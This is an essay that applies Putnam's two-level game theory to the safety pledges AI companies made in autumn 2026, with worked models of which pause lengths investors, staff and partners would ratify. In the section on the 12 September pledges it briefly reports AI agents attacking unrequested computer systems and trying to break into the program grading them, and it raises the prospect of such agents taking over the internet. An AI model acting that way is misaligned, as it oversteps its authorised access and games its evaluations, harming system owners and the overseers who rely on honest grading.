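# Two-Level Games and the Internal Ratification of AI Developers' Safety Pledges

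## The two-level framework and the pledges AI companies have made

A two-level game is a negotiation in which a leader bargains with outsiders while needing the consent of backers at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam proposed the idea in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) to explain negotiations between governments. For example, a president who signs a treaty still has to get it through the Senate, and a finance minister who promises austerity to foreign lenders needs the unions to accept it. The foreign partners know this, which affects what they ask for and how far they trust the answer.

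In 2026 the heads of AI companies were in a similar position. That autumn several of them told rivals, the US government and the public that they would develop their most capable models more carefully, and some said that the whole industry should slow down. A chief executive cannot carry out such a promise alone. Researchers have to work to the slower schedule, directors have to approve it, and investors have to wait longer for revenue. Any of these groups may be strong enough to refuse. If one does, the promise fails even if the chief executive was sincere.

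Little published work seems to apply the theory to AI companies by name. Putnam supplies the definitions and the diplomatic cases, but he did not extend the theory from governments to AI companies, and that extension needs its own defence.

### The Bonn summit of 1978

Putnam began with a case from the mid-1970s, when the Western economies were struggling to recover from the first oil shock. One proposal was for the United States, West Germany and Japan to stimulate demand together and pull the weaker economies along like locomotives. Jimmy Carter's incoming administration pushed the plan hard. The Germans and the Japanese replied that careful managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt of West Germany, like others, also complained that Americans burned too much imported oil and seemed not to care that the dollar was falling. Carter had an energy programme,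 but Congress would not pass it.

At Bonn the leaders traded commitments. Schmidt agreed to additional fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of West Germany's gross national product. Carter committed to lifting price controls on domestic oil by the end of 1980. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda of Japan pledged new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth. Smaller commitments included French and British acquiescence in a round of trade talks and a Japanese promise to restrain exports. The governments then did nearly everything they had promised, which Putnam found more remarkable than the deal itself.

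Putnam found that a faction in each of the three capitals already favoured, for domestic reasons, the policy that foreigners were demanding, but was too weak to get it adopted. This differs from the obvious reading, that each leader accepted something unwelcome to get something he wanted.

In West Germany, officials in the Chancellor's Office and the Economics Ministry had argued privately for more stimulus early in 1978, as had Social Democrats and trade unionists, partly with the 1980 elections in mind. Their opponents were the Finance Ministry, the Free Democrats in the governing coalition, and most of business and banking, especially the leadership of the central bank. Schmidt privately agreed with the expansionists but posed in public as reluctant to the end. Only his closest advisers suspected that he had "let himself be pushed" into a policy he favoured.

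Similarly, in Japan, business interests, the trade ministry and some ruling-party politicians used American pressure as one of their main arguments against a stubborn Ministry of Finance. One disgruntled finance official attributed the outcome 70 per cent to foreign pressure and 30 per cent to internal politics, while a trade official guessed the split was fifty-fifty.

American negotiators occasionally even invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports. After the summit, Carter's closest political aides still opposed lifting oil price controls, and opponents in Congress kept blocking it. In April 1979 Carter finally used his administrative powers to lift the controls gradually, so that American prices would reach world levels by October 1981. That was some months later than he had pledged and safely after the next presidential election.

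Putnam concluded from this that the factions would very probably have kept losing without the foreign pressure, and that the pressure would have achieved nothing without the factions, however balanced the package. He conceded that the first claim is a counterfactual and hard to establish. Bonn is also a success that he picked for its clarity, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it, and he called the two-level game a metaphor that still needed to become a theory.

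The aftermath of the Bonn summit counts against the common view that governments cheat whenever they can. The negotiators included no safeguards about who had to act first, and the Germans and the Japanese had irreversibly enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil. He could have accepted their concessions and done nothing. Yet almost nobody on either side of the debate within his administration treated the Bonn pledge as irrelevant. Pledges without enforcement can evidently influence domestic decisions, at least when somebody in the country wants them kept.

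### Putnam's terms

Putnam divided a negotiation into two stages. At Level I, the negotiators bargain and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, the members of each side discuss separately whether to accept it. For a company, "external level" and "internal level" are plainer names. This order simplifies the explanation, but in practice leaders consult their own side first, and a foreseeable refusal may end a deal before anyone votes. In the 1980s, for example, the American and Iranian governments both seem to have favoured trading arms for hostages, but the talks collapsed as soon as the public heard of them.

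The *chief negotiator* acts at both levels. In the simplest version of the model, the negotiator has no opinions and only seeks a deal that the home side will like. Putnam then dropped that assumption because real leaders have their own aims. They may hope that an agreement will make them popular, or they may, like Schmidt, use it to win an argument at home that they would otherwise lose. Some pursue their own idea of the national interest even when it does them great harm. A chief negotiator with preferences can also veto a deal. Putnam judged that perhaps 80 per cent of the American public and of the Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty in 1919 with certain reservations, and that the main allies could have accepted those reservations too. Woodrow Wilson rejected them, and the treaty failed in Washington.

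Putnam used *ratification* in a much broader sense than the legal one, to mean any process, formal or informal, by which the home side has to endorse an agreement or put it into effect. A two-thirds vote in the US Senate is a formal example. Ratification can also fail informally, as when a debtor government agrees on austerity with the International Monetary Fund but the country's unions withhold the cooperation the programme needs. The process does not have to be democratic, and in 1930 the Japanese military had a special say over the London Naval Treaty.

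Putnam called the people at Level II constituents. Many constituents can only complain about a pledge, so the narrower term *ratifier* here means a person or group whose refusal would stop a pledge from taking effect.

Both sides have to ratify the same text, so each can only accept or reject it. An amendment counts as a rejection unless the other side accepts it. This makes the *no-agreement outcome*, meaning whatever happens if the deal falls through, central to the theory. Ratifiers compare the proposal with that outcome, not with the deal they would have written themselves. Congresswoman Lynn Martin, whom Putnam quotes, backed the 1986 tax reform despite her worries about the bill because the alternative was no reform at all. The less a breakdown would hurt a group, the harder that group is to satisfy. For example, workers in two-income households are more willing to strike than sole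 breadwinners.

The framework's central term is the *win-set*, which contains every agreement that a side's ratifiers would accept over no agreement. Two negotiators can make a lasting deal only where their win-sets overlap, and one can calculate the overlap with some assumptions about who wants what. If the win-sets don't overlap, negotiating skill cannot produce a lasting deal. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but each was rejected in one capital or the other.

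### From governments to companies

None of these definitions requires a state. Putnam's basic scenario is a meeting between negotiators for two organisations, and his examples include heads of government, union and management representatives, party leaders in a coalition, and ethnic-group leaders. The formal part of the theory therefore fits an AI company easily. It is harder to say whether companies work enough like countries internally for his predictions to apply to them.

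At the external level, the chief executive of an AI company deals with rivals and governments. A rival can respond to the company's restraint with restraint of its own, while a government can hold off on passing a law or pass one that also binds the company's rivals.

The internal level consists of the staff, the board, the investors, the suppliers of chips and computing power, and the largest customers. Few of them vote on a pledge. Engineers ratify it by doing the work, and investors by staying in for the next funding round. To count "votes", Putnam had to assume that different forms of political power reduce to some common denominator. That assumption is more demanding in a company, where there is no obvious way to weigh a director's vote against a researcher's resignation.

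The test for a ratifier also shortens the list considerably. An employee who dislikes a pledge is only a constituent if the company could replace them within a month. The only team that knows how to run the training process, or a lender who can call in a loan, may well be a ratifier even without a board seat.

The no-agreement outcome is less clear. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described the politics around the September pledges. Midterm elections were 51 days away, legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to keep the chamber in session and act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. A director who expects Congress to act will compare a voluntary pledge with a harsher law, and will accept demanding terms. If she expects Congress to do nothing, she will compare the pledge with business as usual,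 in which her company and its rivals all keep racing, and she may accept only weak terms. Two directors who fully agree about the dangers of AI can therefore disagree about the same pledge because they expect different things from Congress.

The chief negotiator is usually the chief executive, though the events of autumn 2026 complicate even that.

### Recipients and conditions

The consequences of breaking a safety pledge depend on who received it. A rival that sees a company break its pledge can speed up again, and a government can legislate. The public has weaker tools, but it includes the company's customers and the people the company hopes to hire.

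Commitments to governments need not involve rivals. Newsday reported that an executive order President Donald Trump signed earlier in 2026 lets the federal government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary, and a developer that takes part accepts a possible delay regardless of what its competitors decide.

Pledges also differ in whether they depend on what rivals do. An unconditional pledge binds the company from the day it is made, so the ratifiers must accept limits at once, even while rivals continue at full speed. A conditional pledge requires nothing until others act. It is easy to announce because nobody inside the company has to accept anything yet, so the announcement is little evidence of whether the ratifiers would go along. Conditional pledges do have an advantage at the internal level. When the condition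 is met, the ratifiers get their rivals' restraint in return, and some who would refuse to slow down alone may agree to slow down together.

The main pledges and proposals of autumn 2026 sort as follows.

| Date (2026) | Pledge or proposal | Recipient | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Anthropic gives outside evaluators continuing access | The public; governments asked to require the same of others | Unconditional |
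| 12 September | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress | Rivals and governments | Conditional on the rest of the industry and, in part, on government support |
| 12 September | Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorse pacing | The public | No terms |
| 29 September | Six companies promise four layers of controls and audits | The US government and the public | Unconditional, without legal force |
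| November | Amodei outlines a law on frontier AI | Legislators | Binding on all developers if enacted; Anthropic takes some first steps alone |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman propose limits on capability | Rivals | Conditional on agreement |

### The three steps of 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called on the industry on 12 September to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had started to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement, and that this could outpace anyone's ability to control the results if left unchecked. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried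 to break into the program that was grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet.

Amodei called the remedy *pacing*, a term that employees of AI companies had put into circulation with an open letter that July. He distinguished it from a pause. Training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He hoped that slowing down might give developers an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. He also wrote that a coordinated strategy would provide this time without the companies losing commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. In two-level terms, these assurances address particular ratifiers, since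 investors would worry about the companies' commercial advantage and Washington about the national lead.

The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives a team from an outside body, such as the testing organisation METR, continuing access like that of an employee. The team checks whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, reports incidents, and helps to assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.
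2. *Democratic coordination.* Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of the useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, Amodei noted, and would need government support.
3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, so far as they can, and take the problem of verifying compliance seriously.

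Anthropic took the first step alone and immediately. This is a substantial commitment that bears directly on ratification, because an outsider with an employee's view of the company can see whether staff are carrying out what the chief executive promised. But it does not slow anything down. Only the second and third steps limit the pace, and they depend on the rest of the industry and on governments, respectively. When Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace", "we" could have meant Anthropic or the industry. The steps show that it meant the industry, since Anthropic's only unconditional promise in September was to let evaluators in.

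Even the conditional part had a limit. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei argued that pacing among democracies can go no further than the lead American companies hold over Chinese ones, because beyond that point projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

Berkowitz timed the endorsements, which came within nine hours of Amodei's essay. Amodei published it at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI arm, formerly xAI, quoted the essay with the words "Dario is right." Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and added that the details needed working through.

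All three men endorsed a general direction, but none named a step his company would take, a date or a condition, so a board or workforce had little to refuse. Altman was more specific in an interview that *Fortune* released the same day. He said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. In terms of two-level politics, this is more interesting than his endorsement, because staying private keeps public shareholders, a large new group with an interest in growth, out of the company's internal level for now.

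Berkowitz reports that late that night David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, challenged the conditional form of the proposal. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace voluntarily without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the leading companies. The challenge is partly fair, because a company that offers to slow down only if others do may be using the condition to avoid slowing down. But it may equally have backers who would accept a joint slowdown and veto a unilateral one, and outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart.

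### The White House Accord of 29 September

Seventeen days later Trump gathered the industry's leaders at the White House and signed a document with them. The administration called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had just ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The commitments fit on one page, and the signatures are on a second.

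Six people signed for the companies: Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company undertook to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists one by one:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
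2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees to it that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work, receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but that they were committed to them either way. Trump called the pledge "morally binding". Mascellino points out that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation but found that other questions about governing frontier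 AI remained unanswered.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may go. Several of the same executives had called for a slowdown before the gathering, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. The six companies already followed several of the practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). A pledge so close to what a company already does will fall inside almost any win-set. That all six signed is therefore very weak evidence of what their backers would accept if a pledge began to reduce revenue or cause delays.

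The fourth layer is the exception, at least in design. Companies are to report the findings of their safety teams and auditors to independent directors, who on paper can overrule management. Where no committee of such directors existed before, the chief executive has promised to create a new ratifier. Such a committee could later block a risky launch or hold a chief executive to a promise that the rest of the company wanted to drop.

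The list of names raises the question of who speaks for a company. Altman endorsed pacing for OpenAI on 12 September, but Brockman, its president, signed the accord on the 29th, while Altman was giving the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference. At Google, Hassabis spoke up in September, but Pichai signed the accord. Putnam thought foreign governments had good reason to insist on dealing with a head of government, since a higher-ranking leader usually has more goodwill and favours to win consent with at home. By that reasoning, Pichai's signature should carry more weight than Hassabis's post, but it does not commit Google to anything on pace.

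Huang's presence is even odder because Nvidia supplies the chips AI companies depend on, so a signatory at the external table was also one of the backers at other signatories' internal tables. Putnam noticed something similar in mining negotiations, where the same multinational might advise both the home and the host government, but he left the consequences for later work.

The participants described the accord differently. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks, in Basu's telling, treated it as the job done. Negotiators often describe one agreement differently to different audiences. Putnam thought that players at both tables would tolerate some of this, but he judged an agreement by what happened afterwards, because "in the end either energy prices rise or they don't."

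### The proposals of November and December

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) moved from voluntary steps to legislation. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he credited the White House Accord with advocating similar steps across the industry. That credit is generous, because the accord's third layer calls for outside assessments of a company's controls, which an auditor could carry out in periodic visits, and includes nothing equivalent to an evaluator with an employee's continuing access.

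His outline for a law rests on five principles:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing of the frontier as a whole

The government would be able to block risky training, and a company would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. Amodei still considered a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic had taken what he called first steps towards following the framework on its own, and hoped to formalise them over time.

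The turn to legislation changes the problem of consent inside a company. With a voluntary pledge, an investor can always ask why the company should hold back while competitors do not. A law removes that objection because refusing to comply would put the company in breach. The chief executive therefore needs his backers only to tolerate his lobbying for restraint, which is a much smaller request than asking them to ratify the restraint itself. Amodei's position seems to resemble Schmidt's, in that he may find it easier to have a policy pressed on him from outside than to impose it himself, though Amodei has asked for the pressure in public.

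OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman took another route on 30 November, proposing that AI companies agree among themselves to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported that month in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would move over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick, an idea they took from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

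Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published. He gave the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he thought perplexity was a poor measure because it misses much of what makes a model capable and developers could easily game it. He also argued that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results.

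An exchange like this is a clear case of external bargaining, in which two rivals negotiate how to measure a limit before either has accepted one. The choice of measure also matters to the backers, because until the companies agree on one, investors and research teams at OpenAI or Anthropic cannot tell how much they would lose under a limit and have nothing definite to ratify or refuse.

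## How to work out which pledges a company can accept

OpenAI and Anthropic still disagree about how to measure a limit on capability. The length of a pause is much easier to measure, so it makes a better first case for working out what a company's backers would accept. Call the pledge x and the no-agreement outcome r. A ratifier accepts x if x is at least as good for that ratifier as r. The company's win-set is the overlap of what its ratifiers accept:

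W = { x : uₖ(x) ≥ uₖ(r) for every ratifier k }

Here uₖ(x) is the value that ratifier k places on outcome x. As before, a deal between two companies must lie in both win-sets.

Putnam defined the win-set as the agreements that would gain the necessary majority in a vote. The formula above is stricter because each ratifier, as defined here, can stop the pledge alone. Some political scientists also apply the stricter rule to governments. *Veto players in presidential regimes* assumes that a proposal will pass if it improves on the status quo for every player with a veto, and that policy is more likely to change when many proposals meet that test.

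### A worked example

In this invented example, companies A and B are discussing a joint pause in training of 0 to 12 months, the same length for both. Each ratifier has an ideal length, i, and loses one point for each month the actual pause is longer or shorter than that. If the talks fail, neither company pauses, so r = 0.

A ratifier whose ideal pause is i months loses i points if there is no pause. The ratifier will therefore accept any pause within i months of that ideal, which means any pause from 0 to 2i months.

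| Company | Ratifier | Ideal pause (months) | Accepts (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Investors | 2.5 | 0 to 5 |
| A | Cloud partner | 3 | 0 to 6 |
| A | Staff | 6 | 0 to 12 |
| B | Investors | 4 | 0 to 8 |
| B | Staff | 5 | 0 to 10 |

Investors can have an ideal above zero because they share the risk of a disaster, and some may doubt that the race is profitable. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

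A's win-set runs from 0 to 5 months and B's from 0 to 8, so the two companies can agree on any pause of up to 5 months. A's investors set that limit for both companies. A's chief executive can't raise it by persuading the staff, who would already accept a year, but could raise it by persuading the investors. If the investors' ideal pause rose from 2.5 to 4 months, A's limit would rise from 5 months to only 6, because the cloud partner would refuse anything longer.

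The chief executive's own preferences can narrow the range further. In *The Six-Party Talks*, a study of the negotiations over North Korea's nuclear weapons, Roesch gives the government and the people it answers to separate win-sets and counts only the agreements that fall in both. If A's chief executive wanted a one-month pause, he would sign nothing longer than two months, whatever his backers thought. Roesch also considers the case where the government could accept a deal with the foreign side but the people it answers to could not. He expects the government to try to bypass them, and he attributes broken agreements to the failure of such attempts.

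### Whether the rival matches the pause

Now suppose B will not pause. A's investors expect to lose customers during any pause, so their ideal pause falls from 2.5 months to 0.5. They will accept at most one month, so A's limit drops from five months to one even though no other ratifier has changed position.

Short unmatched pauses do occur. Altman said that the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026), and Amodei disclosed a training delay in his November essay (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). But Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down" (quoted in Axios, 2026), so the staff's ideal, like the investors', might fall if a rival pressed ahead.

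*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an economic reason why matching should matter so much. Gan models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner, including better odds of winning the market, but bears only part of the extra risk of catastrophe. If all three slow down together, no company's odds of winning change. In the main calibration, the companies take 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff.

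Gan attributes about 65 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk to competition for the market in the main calibration, and 44 per cent in a milder one. When one company slows to the common pace by itself, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than under a rule that binds everyone. A's investors have this effect in mind when they cut their ideal to two weeks. The figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts, because the inputs come from a scenario in which racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

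Gan also concludes that the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race. Even if every company had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety research, five times the baseline, the risk would fall only from 75 per cent to about 54 per cent. Under the common rule, it would be about 4 per cent.

In practice, ratifiers have to guess whether a rival will match a pledge. Suppose A would be committed to its pause either way, and its investors think B is 50% likely to pause too. They average their losses over the two cases and accept a pause of up to three months. If they thought B was 75% likely to pause, they would accept up to four. A can therefore promise a longer pause as its investors become more confident that B will pause, even if nobody at A changes what they want.

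*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how much can depend on this guess. It models two profit-maximizing firms that share the risk of a disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable and the firms can hold each other to a safe pace. At intermediate levels of risk, both patterns are stable, and a firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

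Secrecy makes it harder to believe that a rival will match a pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it harder to keep to a safe pace if each can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because a cheat can build a larger lead before the other responds. A longer pause may also be harder to trust. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power would keep growing during a pause between the United States and China even if both complied, so a secret effort begun late in the pause would overtake the frozen frontier faster than one begun early. A's investors might therefore trust B to keep to a two-month pause but not a twelve-month one.

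A pledge may also raise antitrust problems. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses a scheme in which companies use the same auditor, and each promises to pause certain work if the auditor reports that any company's model has failed a set of tests. This might count as a coordinated restraint on output under antitrust law, since one company's failure would reduce another's production. Companies that paused because a law or regulation required it would not be violating antitrust law, so legislation would also remove a reason for company lawyers to object.

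### What a regulator would otherwise do

In the matched pause example, suppose a regulator will impose a 12-month pause if the companies agree on nothing, but will drop the plan if they agree on something. Then r = 12. The imposed pause is 9.5 months too long for A's investors, and no shorter pause would be worse for them. The staff's ideal is 6 months, so 0 and 12 are equally far from what they want, and they accept everything in between. Every ratifier at both companies will therefore accept any pause up to 12 months.

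A threat of two or four months does not have a smaller effect in the same direction. In general, a ratifier accepts everything between r and 2i − r, which gives these results for the two companies:

| Pause the regulator would impose (months) | A's win-set | B's win-set | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 5 |
| 2 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 6 | 2 to 3 |
| 4 | 4 only | 4 only | 4 only |
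| 8 | 4 to 8 | 2 to 8 | 4 to 8 |
| 12 | 0 to 12 | 0 to 12 | 0 to 12 |

If a two-month rule is coming, A's investors refuse any pledge over three months, because the rule already gives them close to what they want. They would have accepted five months if no rule were coming. A four-month rule is longer than the investors and the cloud partner want but shorter than the staff want. Each group blocks any move towards the other, so the voluntary pledge can only repeat the rule. The threatened rule has to exceed what the most cautious ratifier wants before it makes the range of acceptable pledges much wider.

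This may matter for the law that Amodei outlined in November. Its wait of 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one is at the low end of this table. If investors became certain that such a law would pass, they might be less willing to promise anything beyond it.

A strong threat makes both a 12-month pause and a two-week pause acceptable, and A's investors still prefer 2.5 months. To get a long pause, the regulator would have to announce how long a voluntary pause must be to prevent the rule.

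### Staff who refuse a short pause

Suppose again that there is no regulator, and that A's staff refuse any pause shorter than six months while its investors accept no more than five. A's win-set is then empty, so the company cannot ratify a pause of any length, even though every group at A would like one.

Staff whose ideal pause is six months would not take this position if they compared each offer with no pause, because even a week would be an improvement. But staff and investors may disagree about what happens without a deal. Staff who want nine months and expect a regulator to impose 12 would accept only 6 to 12 months, while investors who expect no regulation would still accept no more than five. Staff may also think that a token pause is worse than none because it would ease public pressure for a long one. In either case, the chief executive might do more to restore the win-set by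 changing what people expect than what they want.

### Three influences on the size of a win-set

Putnam grouped the influences on a win-set's size under three headings. The first is the preferences and possible coalitions of the people at home, including how much they would lose if the talks failed. Putnam added that who takes part can change. Publicity often draws in groups with little to lose from a breakdown, which shrinks the win-set, as seems to have happened on both sides of the Panama Canal negotiations. Woodrow Wilson hoped publicity would have the opposite effect when he toured the country in 1919 to rally support for the Versailles Treaty, but he failed. A company that announces a pledge before consulting its backers runs a similar risk.

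Coalitions can also change because a deal offers something that nobody could get at home, which Putnam called *synergistic linkage*. His example is a majority that opposes lifting oil price controls but includes people who would switch sides in return for export jobs. Their own government cannot create those jobs by itself, but a foreign government can by stimulating its economy. In a pause pledge, the rival's restraint is the equivalent of those jobs. A's investors cannot vote for B to slow down, so only the external negotiation can give them that option.

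Second, the size of the win-set depends on institutions. A two-thirds requirement almost always gives a smaller win-set than a simple majority does, and Putnam thought that the Japanese habit of seeking broad consensus had the same effect. Strong party discipline enlarges the win-set, because leaders can count on support for a wider range of deals.

A ratifier's voting rule can greatly change how long a pause it will accept. Suppose A's investors are five funds with equal votes and ideal pauses of 1, 2, 2.5, 4 and 5 months. By simple majority, they would accept a pause of up to five months, as in the original example. The limit would fall to four months if approval required four of the five votes, and to two months if it required all five.

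The third heading covers what the negotiators do, such as offering side payments. The Carter White House promised public works projects to wavering senators to win approval of the Panama Canal Treaty. Putnam argued that a side payment should go to whoever can change the result, regardless of the payment's value to the country as a whole. At company A, that means the investors. A side payment worth one point to them raises the company's limit from five months to six. A second point would not raise it further because the cloud partner would refuse anything longer, and no side payment to the staff would raise the limit.

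Negotiators can also draw on personal goodwill. Members of the United Auto Workers who disliked a profit-sharing plan said of their leader, Walter Reuther, that "if the Red Head wants it, I will go along." A founder whom the staff trust may have similar goodwill. But Putnam noted that negotiators do not always want the largest possible win-set, since a narrow one can get them better terms from the other side.

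### Differences of degree and opposed aims

On some issues, which Putnam called *homogeneous*, everybody at home wants the same thing and disagrees only about how hard to push for it. In a wage dispute, for example, all the workers want more pay, but some are more willing to strike for it. The negotiator's task is then straightforward, because every further concession from the other side makes ratification more likely.

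On *heterogeneous* issues, some people think a deal goes too far and others think it does not go far enough. Some American critics of the Versailles Treaty, for example, thought it punished the losers too severely, while others thought it let them off too lightly, so a tougher treaty would have won some votes and lost others.

The length of a pause is an issue of this second kind. A's investors and staff both prefer a short pause to none, but once it passes 2.5 months the investors want it shorter and the staff want it longer. The rival's side of the bargain is closer to the first kind, since almost everyone at A would want B to slow down at least as much as A does and accept stricter checks. A's chief executive can therefore improve the odds of ratification by getting firmer guarantees from B, but not simply by making the pause longer or shorter.

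Putnam thought that opposed aims within a side could help a negotiation, partly because they give people allies on the other side. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including senior people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, signed the July statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI. On this question, a safety researcher at OpenAI may have more in common with one at Anthropic than with OpenAI's investors.

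His other reason is that a divided country may be able to ratify more deals than a united one. Suppose 45 per cent of the people at home would accept only deal P, 45 per cent would accept only deal Q, and 10 per cent prefer Q but would accept either. Each deal beats no agreement by 55 to 45, so both are in the win-set. If instead 90 per cent would accept only P and 10 per cent would accept either, only P is in the win-set.

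But the argument relies on majority voting. If the two blocs of 45 per cent could each veto a deal, the divided country could accept neither P nor Q. A board of directors votes, so Putnam's point may hold there. Investors, a cloud supplier and an indispensable research team can each stop a pledge, so opposed aims among them are more likely to empty the win-set than to enlarge it.

### What later models changed

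Putnam hoped his metaphor would lead to mathematical models, and several political scientists have since built some. Many were testing the *Schelling conjecture*, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It holds that strict backers at home help a negotiator, because the other side must offer more to get any deal.

*Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations* (Milner and Rosendorff, 1997) found that this works only while the legislature is not too hawkish. With an election added to the model, the executive can no longer predict exactly what the legislature will accept. Deeper divisions between executive and legislature then make a failed ratification more likely and weaken the executive's influence over the foreign country. A company's chief executive who misjudges investors may likewise sign a pledge they refuse, even when another pledge would have satisfied everyone.

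In *Modeling Compromise at the International Table*, Butler (2004) objected to how Milner and Rosendorff calculated the deal. They used the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains over no agreement. Butler argued that when losses rise linearly, this method rules out the compromise one would expect.

The invented companies have the same problem. Suppose the two chief executives share their investors' ideals of 2.5 and 4 months. A pause of x months between those ideals gives A a gain of 5 − x points and B a gain of x points. The product of these gains is largest at 2.5 months, which is A's ideal. If losses grow with the square of the distance instead, the solution moves to about 2.9 months, but the win-sets stay the same. One can therefore be more confident about which pauses are possible than about which one the companies will choose.

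Mo (1995), in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, asked when negotiators would choose to give somebody at home a veto. Negotiators refuse if the other country is unsure what they want and the proposed veto-holder's views are too far from their own. Otherwise, they give a veto to a surprisingly wide range of people, partly because the other country learns something about the negotiator from the choice. By this reasoning, when a chief executive lets a cautious board committee block launches, rivals also learn something about his intentions.

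Earlier models mostly assumed that only one side needed domestic approval, but Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, assumed that both did. If the other side's backers are lax or moderate, a negotiator who must satisfy strict backers does better than one who needs no approval, and the other side does worse. When the sides lack full information, this result can reverse, and in one equilibrium they delay so long that both end up worse off than if neither had needed approval. In *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining*, Tarar (2005) added that a president elected by the whole nation benefits from being constrained, but a leader with a narrower constituency need not. The benefit may therefore not apply to a chief executive whom a few large investors can dismiss.

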